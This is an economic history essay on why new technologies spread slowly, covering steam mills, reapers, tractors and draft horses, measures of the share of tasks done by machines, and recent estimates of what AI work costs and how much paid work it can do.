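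Hornbeck and colleagues estimated that switching from water to steam cost a mill about two months of revenue, and that about 90 percent of this cost was sunk investment in water power. This small cost could hold back steam for decades, even though only 2 percent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Steam had high fixed costs, so small new mills kept opening with waterwheels, and the ones that survived and grew then had sunk investments of their own. Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in.

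Counties with poor sites for waterwheels had fewer mills at first, but they adopted steam sooner. The number of mills grew by 22 percent more during the 1850s for each standard deviation less water power a county had. Early adopters also made steam cheaper for their neighbours by spreading knowledge of how to install and repair engines. Mill owners had no reason to consider this benefit when deciding whether to adopt steam, so it spread more slowly than was best for the economy.

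Hornbeck and colleagues simulated a new technology with the same switching costs but low fixed costs and higher running costs. It spread quickly because small new firms chose it from the start.

### How large a farm needs a reaper

Fixed costs also mean that a machine saves money only above a minimum scale. In 1966 the economic historian Paul David used this idea to explain why American farmers were slow to buy the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain. Inventors had working reapers in the early 1830s, but sales rose sharply only in the 1850s.

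A reaper costs the same whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, while the labour it saves grows with the area. The threshold is the farm size at which the two are equal:

$$\text{threshold in acres} = \frac{\text{yearly cost of the reaper}}{\text{labour cost saved per acre}}$$

David measured the reaper's cost and the labour it saved in days of a farm labourer's pay. Around 1850 a reaper cost 97.6 days' pay. He assumed that it lasted ten years and that interest was 6 percent a year, charged on half the price because the machine lost value steadily. The yearly cost was thus 13 percent of the price, or 12.7 days' pay. The reaper saved 0.273 days of labour per acre, so it was worth buying on farms with more than 46.5 acres of grain. The average in Illinois was about 25 acres.

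By the mid-1850s, wages had risen faster than the price of reapers, so a reaper now cost 73.8 days' pay and the threshold fell to 35 acres. Farms were also planting more grain, which put many more of them above the threshold. David concluded that these two changes explained much of the rush to buy reapers.

Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that farmers did not each need to own a reaper, because they could share one or pay someone to bring one. Two neighbours with 25 acres apiece could buy a reaper together and be above the 1850 threshold. Olmstead found evidence of both practices, but he gave more weight to improvements in the reaper itself, since the machines of the 1830s were much less reliable than those of the 1850s.

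The threshold also depends heavily on how long a reaper lasts. If it lasts five years instead of ten, the same calculation gives a threshold of 82 acres in 1850. So David's figures are best used to show how the calculation works and how quickly a modest change in relative prices can attract many buyers. Where users can easily share a machine, the relevant scale is that of the whole group.

### Computer vision before general-purpose models

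*Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues, applied similar reasoning to AI. They asked which tasks it would be worth paying AI to do, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked which jobs AI could affect. They chose computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were fairly well understood.

The researchers began with lists of the tasks in each American occupation and picked out those that depend on looking at something. They then surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a system would have to be. They used the answers to estimate the cost of adapting an existing vision model to the task, including data, engineering and computing, and compared it with the wages employers paid for the same work.

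One example is a small bakery where bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. With five bakers earning $48,000 each, a camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year. The system would cost far more than that to build and maintain, so it is cheaper for the bakers to keep checking the ingredients themselves.

Tasks that vision systems could do accounted for about 1.6 percent of American wages outside farming. At the costs of the time, replacing people was worthwhile for only 23 percent of those wages, or roughly 0.4 percent of the total. The main obstacle was scale, as it had been with the reaper. A system that one bakery could not afford might be worthwhile for a chain, or for a software company that sold it to thousands of bakeries.

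The result dates from a period when each use needed its own engineering project. General-purpose models can now interpret photographs by following instructions in ordinary language, which removes much of the fixed cost that kept the bakery from automating. The method still applies, but the 23 percent figure is for older technology.

### What AI work costs when people check it

Users of a general-purpose model pay mainly for the text it reads and writes, and the price of that text has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the system behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. That price fell from 20 dollars per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor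 of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI cautioned that they might not last.

These are prices for a fixed level of quality. Companies usually want the best model they can get, and newer models often write far more text while working on a problem, so the cost of a task can fall much more slowly than the price per token.

A price per token also leaves out failed attempts and the time people spend checking the output. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) included both. The researchers asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations for real pieces of work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Other experts then compared the AI's version with a human one without knowing which was which. On average, a task took a professional about seven hours, worth $361 at typical wages, and reviewing a finished piece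 of work took just under two hours, worth $86. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task.

A comparison of only the first and last figures makes the model more than 400 times cheaper. But GPT-5's work was as good as the professional's, or better, in only about 39 percent of cases. Suppose a company lets the model try once, has a professional review the result, and has the professional do the whole job if the result is not good enough. The expected cost is

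$$\text{model} + \text{review} + (1-p)\times\text{human work}$$

where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Using the costs from *GDPval*, this gives:

| Successful attempts | Expected cost per task | Saving against 361 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 24 percent | 361 dollars | none |
| 39 percent (GPT-5) | 307 dollars | 15 percent |
| 71 percent | 192 dollars | 47 percent |
| 95 percent | 105 dollars | 71 percent |
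| 100 percent | 87 dollars | 76 percent |

OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, only a few months after the original study. The table suggests that this improvement roughly tripled the saving, and that the price of the model's work hardly mattered, because the expected cost would have fallen by less than one dollar if GPT-5 had been free.

Reviewing is now the bottleneck, as carding was for the spinning jenny. As long as a professional spends two hours reviewing every result, the work cannot become much more than four times cheaper, however good the model is. A company can avoid this limit by checking only some of the results or by having another AI system check them, but it then has to pay for any errors that are missed. Those errors may cost little in a draft sales brochure, but in a bridge design they could cost more than the company saved.

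The calculation also favors AI in some ways, because each *GDPval* task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas in an office somebody has to work out what is needed and find them. But it also understates AI's usefulness, since a professional can often fix a flawed draft faster than they could redo the work from scratch.

### From possible to worthwhile

Companies also have to rearrange work around the new system, which means connecting it to their records, deciding who is responsible for its mistakes and retraining people. Suppose this costs 500,000 dollars. At a success rate of 71 percent, each task saves about 170 dollars, so a firm with 1,000 such tasks a year recovers its money in about three years, while a firm with 100 needs almost thirty. David's threshold applies here, and so does Olmstead's objection, because a software supplier can do much of the work once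 and spread the cost over many customers.

In one respect, AI is easier for a new firm to adopt than steam was, because the firm can pay for a model by the task without having to buy anything like an engine. The simulation by Hornbeck and colleagues suggests that technologies with low fixed costs spread quickly through new firms. Much like the owner of a water mill, an established company will find it harder to switch if it has just spent heavily on other software or if its procedures were designed for a person to do each step.

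A machine can therefore be able to do a task long before it takes over that task. France had a working spinning jenny in 1771 but only about 900 of them by 1790. That delay came mostly from wages and the price of the machine, while in American mills it came from investments that owners had already made. For the office work in *GDPval*, the price of the AI itself hardly mattered by 2025, so further delay depends on reliability, checking and the cost of reorganizing. A forecast based only on what AI can do omits these sources of delay, which may not shrink as fast as computing gets cheaper.

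## Tractors and draft horses on American farms

Tractors replaced draft animals on American farms over about fifty years, one task at a time. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008), farmers kept more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, or three or four on an average farm. These animals pulled ploughs, mowers and wagons. By 1960 fewer than 3 million were left. Economists have used this decline to study why good machines spread slowly and to ask whether machines could replace human workers in the same way.

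### The decline in numbers

Official figures compiled by Olmstead and Rhode (2001) in *Reshaping the Landscape* show that the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, then fell by an average of about 5 percent a year until 1960. Farmers owned about a million tractors by 1929 and more than 4.5 million by 1960. The table compares the pulling power available from the animals and the tractors, in millions of horsepower.

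| Year | Animals | Tractors | Tractors' share of power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11 percent | 4 percent |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40 percent | 14 percent |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65 percent | 23 percent |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88 percent | 47 percent |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97 percent | 72 percent (1959) |

Animal power shrank by about 2 percent a year in the 1920s and 1930s, 5.5 percent in the 1940s and 9 percent in the 1950s. The rate rose in large part because fewer animals remained, while the absolute loss stayed between 3 and 6 million horsepower in every decade.

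Total power more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960, while the area of harvested cropland stayed roughly constant. So only about a fifth of the tractors' power replaced power lost from draft animals, and the rest was additional. The two right-hand columns differ because large farms bought tractors first. Neither column measures the automated share of farm work, since many farm tasks involved no pulling.

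Tractors also freed land. A mature horse ate the yield of about three acres a year. In 1915, American horses and mules consumed the crops from 93 million acres, including 14 million acres for animals in cities and mines. By 1960 they needed only 5 million. Another 80 million acres of pasture had fed farm horses and mules, and most of that pasture went to cattle. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra food almost certainly lowered farm prices and added to the farm crisis between the world wars.

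By 1944, tractors were saving about 1.7 billion hours of farm labour a year. About 760 million of those hours had been spent feeding and looking after animals, which was no longer necessary once tractors replaced horses. By 1960 the annual saving had reached at least 3.44 billion hours, equal to 1.7 million full-time workers, or about 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

### Ploughing first, cotton last

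Farmers first used engines for belt work, in which a parked engine uses a belt to drive a machine such as a thresher. Engineers then put steam engines on wheels to pull ploughs. These steam tractors weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into all but the driest soils and sometimes exploded, so few farmers bought them. Gasoline tractors went on sale in 1902 and were at first nearly as heavy. Henry Ford introduced the first successful small tractor, the Fordson, in 1917.

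The Fordson was good at ploughing, which took about 60 percent of the power a wheat farm needed in a year. Farmers could hitch it to the ploughs and harrows they already had. But it sat too low to cultivate (loosen the soil between rows of growing plants to kill weeds) without crushing the crop. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 estimate that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing common grains but only 38 percent in row crops such as corn.

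Manufacturers knew that corn farmers wanted one tractor that could do every job, but they were slow to build it. International Harvester was working on one by 1919. Its executives voted to stop the funding in 1921, and the project survived only because the company's president had set money aside. The resulting tractor, the Farmall, had high clearance and adjustable wheels and went on general sale in 1925. By 1940, general-purpose tractors like it made up more than 90 percent of the leading manufacturers' output.

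Later improvements let tractors do more tasks. A rotating shaft called the power take-off let the tractor's engine drive the machine it was towing, which helped with harvesting. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors practical for hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses for any job.

Machines took over corn and cotton picking later still, replacing hand labor. Corn pickers appeared in the 1920s, but in 1940 only about 10 percent of Iowa farms had one, while 55 percent had a tractor. Practical cotton-picking machines came into use after the Second World War.

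### Why a farm with a tractor kept its horses

Ploughing, cultivating and hauling mostly happen at different times of the year, so the same horses can do all three. The number of horses a farm needs, H, therefore depends on the most demanding task that the tractor cannot do:

$$H = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{tasks left to horses}} h_i$$

where h<sub>i</sub> is the number of horses that task i takes.

Suppose a corn farm keeps six horses and needs all six for ploughing, five for cultivating and two for hauling. A tractor that can only plough lets the farmer sell one horse. If it can also cultivate, the farmer can sell three more, and if it can haul as well, the farmer can sell the last two. If each horse needs three acres of feed, mechanizing ploughing, the heaviest job, frees only three acres, and mechanizing cultivation as well frees another nine.

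According to figures from 1922, a corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs a tractor could not do, and five or six horses could do all the farm's work without one. A farmer who bought a tractor for ploughing therefore paid for the machine and still had to feed nearly all the horses.

This complicates the switching condition, which treats each task separately. Once a farmer has to feed five horses for cultivating, ploughing with them costs little extra. A tractor that would be cheaper if each task had to cover its own share of the horses' upkeep can therefore lose money until it can do nearly all of their work.

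In 1940, 18.6 percent of farms had both a tractor and horses or mules, and only 4.5 percent had a tractor but no horses or mules. So four out of five farms with tractors still kept some of these animals. By 1954, only about a third did.

Southern cotton farms had a similar problem with workers. Gross describes an argument by the economic historian Warren Whatley, who noted that most southern landowners secured cotton pickers through yearly contracts with tenants and sharecroppers (families who farmed a plot for a share of the crop). Because these families were there all year, landowners had little reason to mechanize the work before the harvest. Farmers in Texas and Oklahoma, where migrant workers picked the cotton, bought tractors much sooner. So one task that is hard to automate can preserve jobs in other tasks if employers have to hire people for the whole year.

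### Why tractors took decades to spread

Several economic historians applied Paul David's reaper threshold to tractors. Sally Clarke calculated that a tractor was worth buying on Corn Belt farms of more than 100 acres in 1929, but only about half of those farms had one. She concluded that farmers could not get credit. Gross doubts this, because roughly 80 percent of Midwestern farms had cars when only 25 percent had tractors, and farmers in the Dakotas bought tractors quickly despite widespread foreclosures.

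Olmstead and Rhode object to the threshold itself because it takes farm size as fixed. Many farmers rented or bought more land after getting a tractor, and between 1915 and 1922 at least 40 percent of tractors did some paid work on other farms. Olmstead and Rhode used state data from 1920 to 1959 to estimate how farm size and tractor ownership affected each other. Ten percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor (farms with one divided by farms without) by about 8 percent, and owning tractors made farms larger. But growth in farm size explained only about 8 percent of the spread of tractors, measured by the logarithm of those odds. Cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to wages, explained another 22 percent. The rest is a general change over time, which would include better tractors and anything else that affected the whole country.

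They also found that the horse market slowed the switch to tractors. As tractors spread, horse prices fell, and by 1925 the inflation-adjusted price of a mature horse was less than half its 1915 level. Feed became cheaper too. Farmers in the South, where very few people had tractors yet, could buy horses at half the price of a few years earlier. So many studies may have found tractors and horses about equally expensive to use because horse prices fell until horses could compete.

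Breeders reacted much faster than farmers. Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q" after Tobin's q, which economists use to study company investment. When this ratio fell permanently by 10 percent, the number of colts per horse fell by 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, most of the states with good records had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) as ten years earlier. Horses then made up only 15 to 30 percent of the farm power added in most years, although they still supplied most of the existing power. Farmers kept the animals they already had, whose average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

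Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, dispute that tractors spread slowly. In their model, farmers can rent any input and always choose the cheapest combination. Tractors and horses both supply pulling power, and each needs some human labour. The elasticity of substitution between tractor power and horse power is 5.46, far above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use between tasks, as one would expect if horses and tractors were alternative ways of doing the same task.

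Manuelli and Seshadri fed the actual prices, wages and interest rates into the model and closely reproduced the spread of tractors from 1910 to 1960. They then changed one factor at a time:

- With wages held at their 1910 level, the model had about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. Horses needed more human labour than tractors did, so rising wages made them more expensive to use.
- With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, the model had far too few tractors in every decade. Actual quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955.
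- With horse prices held at their 1910 level, hardly anything changed, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of using it.

The last result counts against Olmstead and Rhode's account of horse prices, but not against their point about feed. The model's close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity every year to match farm output. The years in between are the real test, and there the model does well for tractors but has horses disappearing too fast after 1940.

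Gross objects that a single national measure of quality hides the differences between crops. He compared about 1,000 Midwestern counties before and after general-purpose tractors became common. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland planted with wheat was associated with an extra rise of 0.4 percentage points in the share of farms with a tractor, while corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and corn counties caught up. This held after he accounted for farm size, credit, government relief and distance from dealers. In 1940, tractor owners in wheat counties were also more likely to have a machine from before 1930, while those in corn counties more often had one built after 1935.

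Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930. The difference would have almost vanished by 1940. But he overstates his case when he writes that early tractors could not replace horses on corn farms at any price. By his own figures, 29 percent of Iowa farms had a tractor in 1930, so many corn farmers found one worth buying for part of the work.

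The evidence for wages and the evidence for the range of tasks tractors could do mostly come from different decades. Farm wages did not rise between 1910 and 1930 and fell by half in the early 1930s, so they cannot explain why wheat farmers bought tractors before corn farmers did. Tractor design had largely settled by about 1940, and the number of tractors then rose faster than ever while farm wages doubled. It seems that the range of tasks determined which farms could use a tractor fully, and wages then determined how quickly those farms gave up their horses.

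### Could people go the way of horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief thought that human workers faced a similar decline. In 1982, he argued that earlier machines had replaced muscles while computers were replacing the nervous system, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he compared the future of people in production to what had happened to farm horses after tractors were introduced.

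For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years. But trains brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An observer in 1900 could have cited a century of evidence that machines create work for horses.

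Andy Jones's recent essay *Horses* emphasizes that engines improved steadily but replaced animals abruptly. The farm figures only partly support this, since the replacement took four decades nationally. A single farm, however, could keep most of its horses for years as tractors improved, then sell them all once a tractor could cultivate and haul. Breeding also collapsed within about ten years. If human work followed the same pattern, hiring and training for an occupation would fall well before the number of people working in it did.

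One common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything should specialize in what they are least bad at. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an invented example to show why this did not save horses. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, it saves the tractor a fifth of a day, enough to haul 10 ton-miles. The horse is worth keeping only if hauling 10 ton-miles earns more than the horse's daily upkeep, and the price of hauling falls as tractors become cheaper and more common.

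Tractors made feed cheaper, which helped horses for a while. But horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, which became more expensive as wages rose. AI could likewise make some, but not all, of what people need cheaper.

The essay *What about the horses* argues that people are in a better position than horses were, because engines beat horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI's advantage will vary from task to task and leave people room to specialize. The history of the tractor contradicts the claim about engines. Early tractors were much better at ploughing than at cultivating, which kept horses at work only until engineers designed a tractor that could do both.

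The same essay argues more convincingly that people can use new tools and move to new kinds of work. Tractors replaced farm workers as well as horses, and farm employment fell from the equivalent of 11.7 million full-time jobs in 1910 to 6 million in 1960. Many of these workers found jobs in factories and services. Horses had no comparable new work, because cars and trucks were replacing them in the cities at the same time. But the workers could move only because tractors could not do factory or office work. Readers who replied to the essay pointed out that AI might learn the new tasks too, and that copying an AI system takes minutes, while raising and training a person takes about twenty years.

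People may also prefer some services to come from other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses*, consider this the strongest reason to expect human work to last, and give teachers, coaches and bartenders as examples. Demand for horses has similarly lasted where people want the animal itself, as at the Kentucky Derby. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, almost all for recreation, and more of them were on farms than in 1960. The 1999 total was still only about a fifth of the number that once worked on farms.

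Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can own machines, vote and revolt. These differences could protect people's incomes even if their labour lost most of its value. But ownership alone would protect few people, because the poorer half of the population generally owns about 5 percent of all wealth or less. Most people would therefore depend on a political decision to share the returns. Alaskans made such a decision when they voted two to one for a state fund that invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. In 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884, far less than a year's wages.

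## Measuring the share of tasks done by machines since the eighteenth century

No continuous series of the share of tasks done by machines goes back to the eighteenth century. To build one, a researcher would have to list the tasks in an economy, decide how much weight to give each, and date each switch to machines. Governments have long recorded output, wages and employment, but they have rarely recorded the steps people follow to make things.

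Measures that are easier to obtain can differ widely from the share of tasks done by machines. By 1950, tractors supplied 88 percent of the pulling power on American farms, yet Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did less than half of the tasks in American agriculture that year. The available evidence consists of a detailed survey of manufacturing in the 1890s, some studies of single industries, estimates for the United States since 1950, and recent tests of AI. These sources define tasks and automation differently, so combining their results into one series is not straightforward.

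### Counting tasks equally or by pay

Suppose a shirt workshop pays $70,000 a year in wages for sewing and $10,000 each for cutting, pressing and packing. If machines take over the sewing, the automated share is 25 percent when the four tasks are weighted equally and 70 percent when they are weighted by wages. If machines take over the other three tasks instead, the figures are 75 percent and 30 percent.

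Pay weights have to come from a fixed year. Nobody earns wages for a task that machines do, so the automated share would always be zero if tasks were weighted by current wages. The choice of year largely determines the result. Machines have taken over most work if tasks are weighted by earnings in 1700, when most people farmed. With weights from 2020, as in Davidson's 20 percent milestone for AI, the automated share in 2020 is zero by definition. A forecast that starts near zero and one that starts at 80 percent can therefore describe the same economy.

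Equal weights need no base year, but they depend on how finely someone divides the work. If the workshop's list splits sewing into collars, cuffs, sleeves and side seams, it has seven tasks, and the sewing machine automates 57 percent of them. Nothing in the workshop has changed, and the share by pay is still 70 percent.

Jones and Tonetti count tasks equally when measuring the automated share because their model already includes each task's importance in the terms for how productive machines and people are at it. Weighting the share by importance would count importance twice.

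### Factories in the 1890s

In 1894, Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery affected workers and costs, noting that the men who knew the old methods were "fast passing away". Wright's agents took five years, and the resulting study, *Hand and Machine Labor* (1899), was so detailed that he thought nobody could ever add up its results. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitized the study and added up its results in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*.

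For each of 672 narrowly defined products, the agents found one producer who used traditional hand methods and another who used machines. They listed every step in order, with the tools, power source, workers and time taken. They then scaled both producers' figures to the same quantity of output and matched each hand step to the corresponding machine step or steps.

One product was 100 pairs of men's laced shoes of medium quality. Making them took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in a factory, where 80 of the tasks used steam power. The shoemaker working by hand carved a wooden form for each customer's feet, which took 54 minutes a pair. The factory skipped this task and bought standard forms from a specialist. It also added tasks, such as tending the steam engine.

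Atack and colleagues analysed 610 manufactured products and found that two-thirds of hand tasks had a single counterpart in the factory. Another 28 percent were split up, merged or both, and only 4 percent disappeared. The table gives the share of tasks that used steam or water power.

| | Hand production | Machine production |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks listed | 7,152 | 12,473 |
| Mechanized, tasks counted equally | 2.8 percent | 47.8 percent |
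| Mechanized, tasks weighted by time | 2.7 percent | 51.7 percent |

Powered machines were involved in about half of the work in these factories, and the choice of weights hardly changes this share. In the same data, the factories used 86 percent less labour time than hand producers to make the same goods.

These figures differ partly because a mechanized task still needed a worker. One machine trimmed surplus leather from half-made shoes with a powered blade, but a man had to turn each shoe against the blade, quickly and accurately enough not to ruin it. This counts as automation if the list of tasks includes moving the knife, but if the task listed is trimming the shoe, the machine has only made a person faster at it.

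The other reason is that tasks without powered machinery sped up too. Among tasks with a single counterpart, the factory version took on average 18 percent as long as the hand version. Fewer than half of these tasks used steam, which was associated with a further cut of about two-thirds in the time taken, compared with unpowered tasks in the same factory. In *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022), Atack and colleagues attributed no more than about a third of the total time saved to powered machinery. Much of the rest came from dividing up the work, with the typical factory worker repeating only one of the listed tasks.

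The study also found that mechanization created many tasks. A third of the factory tasks had no counterpart in hand production, though these new tasks took only 16 percent of the working time. About a fifth of them were supervision, inspection and packing. Only 37 percent of the new tasks used powered machinery, so counting only the old tasks would have overstated how mechanized the factories were.

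None of these data give the national share of tasks done by machines. Wright's agents did not choose products at random, and they looked for factories that already used machines, so the data do not measure how common such factories were. Besides, most Americans worked outside manufacturing.

### Weaving, one step at a time

Cotton weaving is the best-documented case of machines taking over one occupation's work across the whole nineteenth century. The economist James Bessen estimated that machines eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The power loom took over two of the handloom weaver's tasks, throwing the shuttle across the loom and beating each new thread into place. Later devices stopped the loom when a thread broke and, by the end of the century, replaced empty bobbins while it ran.

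Each improvement left the weaver fewer tasks per loom, so one weaver could look after more looms. The remaining 2 percent of the labour, which included mending broken threads, was still essential. The number of factory weavers rose over the same period because cheap cloth sold in far larger quantities.

Labour saved is a poor measure of the share of tasks automated. A 98 percent saving means that output per hour of labour rose 50-fold, which could happen either because machines took over most of a weaver's tasks completely or because they sped up all of them. People concentrate on fewer tasks only in the first case.

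### Asking a language model to date automation

To estimate the automated share since 1950, Jones and Tonetti decided to use Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches for sources and writes reports on them. They had considered hiring research assistants to go through the history of each industry.

They first asked the system for a list of essential tasks in an industry, for example 100 tasks in making cars. Each had to be something people could do in principle and something the industry did both in 1950 and today. They told the system not to leave out tasks that are now fully mechanized, such as painting car bodies. The system then estimated how far each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals. A task could be partly automated, say 35 percent, if only some producers had switched or if machines did only part of it. The automated share is the unweighted average over all tasks.

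For American private business as a whole, the results were:

| Year | Done by machines | Left to people | Automation rate since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33 percent | 67 percent | |
| 1975 | 55 percent | 45 percent | 1.6 percent a year |
| 2000 | 72 percent | 28 percent | 1.9 percent a year |
| 2023 | 81 percent | 19 percent | 1.7 percent a year |

The automation rate, x, is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. The human share fell from 67 to 19 percent in 73 years, which gives an average of

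$$x = \frac{1}{73}\,\ln\frac{0.67}{0.19} = \frac{1.26}{73} \approx 1.7 \text{ percent a year}$$

The logarithm is needed because each year machines take tasks from a smaller remainder. The share of all tasks done by machines rose by 22 percentage points in the first period and 9 in the last, but machines took over the remaining tasks at about the same rate in both. At 1.7 percent a year, the number of tasks left to people halves every 40 years.

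The average rate has varied widely between industries. Since 1987 it has been 1.6 percent a year in retail trade, where machines still do only about half the tasks, and 4.2 percent in computers and electronics, where they do more than 85 percent.

The rate cannot have been this high for long before 1950. Projecting 1.7 percent a year backwards implies that machines did no tasks in 1927, but they had already been weaving cloth for a century. If machines did none of these tasks in 1780, an average rate of about a quarter of a percent a year would have brought the share to 33 percent by 1950. Water mills already ground grain in 1780, so the true average was presumably lower. On these figures, automation was several times faster after 1950 than before, although part of the difference could come from how the series was made.

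### How far to trust the series

The factories in Wright's study had mechanized about half of their tasks by the 1890s, while Jones and Tonetti put the automated share for all private business at 33 percent in 1950. The two figures are compatible because Jones and Tonetti include shops and offices, and they told their language model that an automated task is one performed "without human involvement", which would exclude the work of the man at the trimming machine. The measured share depends heavily on the definition, and the model may not have applied the same one to every task and decade.

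The 81 percent figure covers only tasks that existed in 1950, so it leaves out work that appeared later. If new tasks are harder to mechanize at first, as they were in the 1890s, the figure is too high. This bias is smaller if, as Jones and Tonetti assume, most new work is a new procedure for an old task.

Small errors in estimating the automated share of tasks matter more as the human share shrinks. Nobody can judge this share for a whole economy to within five points by reading about it. If the true share for 2023 were 76 percent, the average automation rate would be 1.4 percent a year, and if it were 86 percent, the rate would be 2.1 percent.

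The procedure also needs more checking. Under the instructions for the car industry, the system must consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Their estimate of the rate has already fallen from 2 percent a year, in a February 2026 talk, to 1.7 percent in the late March draft.

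They also tried halving the automation rate, which nearly eliminated the estimated difference between how fast machines and people improve at their tasks. Their conclusions about past growth therefore depend on the automation rate, which came from a chatbot. Theirs is still the only attempt to list the tasks of a modern economy and date their automation over so long a period, and skeptical readers can check the lists task by task.

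### Estimates that need no list of tasks

In 2024 the economists Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu published an estimate of the automated share of tasks, inferred from industry accounts. (Benjamin Jones is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.) When tasks are complements (σ below one), automation raises the share of income that goes to capital, while better machines on already automated tasks lower it. Economists can therefore use data on output and income shares to separate the two effects, provided nothing else makes the economy more productive. Benjamin Jones and Liu assume that people never get better at any task.

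The same approach can be tried on the figures for private business. If people's productivity at each task is constant, the labour productivity term A grows only because workers concentrate on fewer tasks, and the formula for A gives

$$x = (1-\sigma)\,g_A$$

where g<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of A. Jones and Tonetti calculate A from output per unit of labour and labour's share of income, with no list of tasks, and find that it grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. With σ at 0.3, this gives an automation rate of 1.6 percent a year, very close to the 1.7 percent from the language model.

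The match is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because it depends on σ and on how fast people improve at their tasks. With σ at 0.5 the inferred rate would be about 1.2 percent, and with σ at 0.1 it would be 2.1 percent. Even at the original σ, the rate would be 1.3 percent if people also got 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, so the two methods agree only if people have hardly improved since 1950, apart from the gains in education that official statistics already count as more labour.

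Benjamin Jones and Liu find that machines' productivity at the tasks they already do has grown little in manufacturing since 1960, whereas Jones and Tonetti find that it has grown rapidly in every industry they study.

Job ratings are a third source. For O*NET, the US government's occupational database, workers and experts rate how automated each job is, from not at all to completely. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson analysed about 1,500 of these ratings, covering 832 kinds of job between 1999 and 2019. The same job features best predicted a high rating throughout the period, and they mostly reflected traditional kinds of automation. Jobs gradually became more suitable for it. Scholl and Hanson found no sign of a sudden change in the pattern or amount of automation, and increases in a job's rating did not reduce its pay or employment.

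These ratings come from people who do or know the work, unlike the language model's estimates. But a rating of 60 out of 100 does not mean that machines do 60 percent of the tasks. The database also covers only jobs that people still have, so when machines take over an occupation completely, it drops out and the average rating can fall. Weights based on current wages would miss that occupation too. The ratings end in 2019, so they do not cover the AI systems that followed.

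### What share of tasks AI can do now

Researchers now test AI directly on samples of paid work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects from freelancers, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good.

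When the index came out in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, its successor Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic figures cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). This percentage is labeled an automation rate in the index, but it is a success rate at one moment, not the yearly rate x.

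It counts all projects equally. Weighting them by the hours people needed to complete them would not lower the result, at least for the models tested by July, because those models did as well or slightly better on longer projects.

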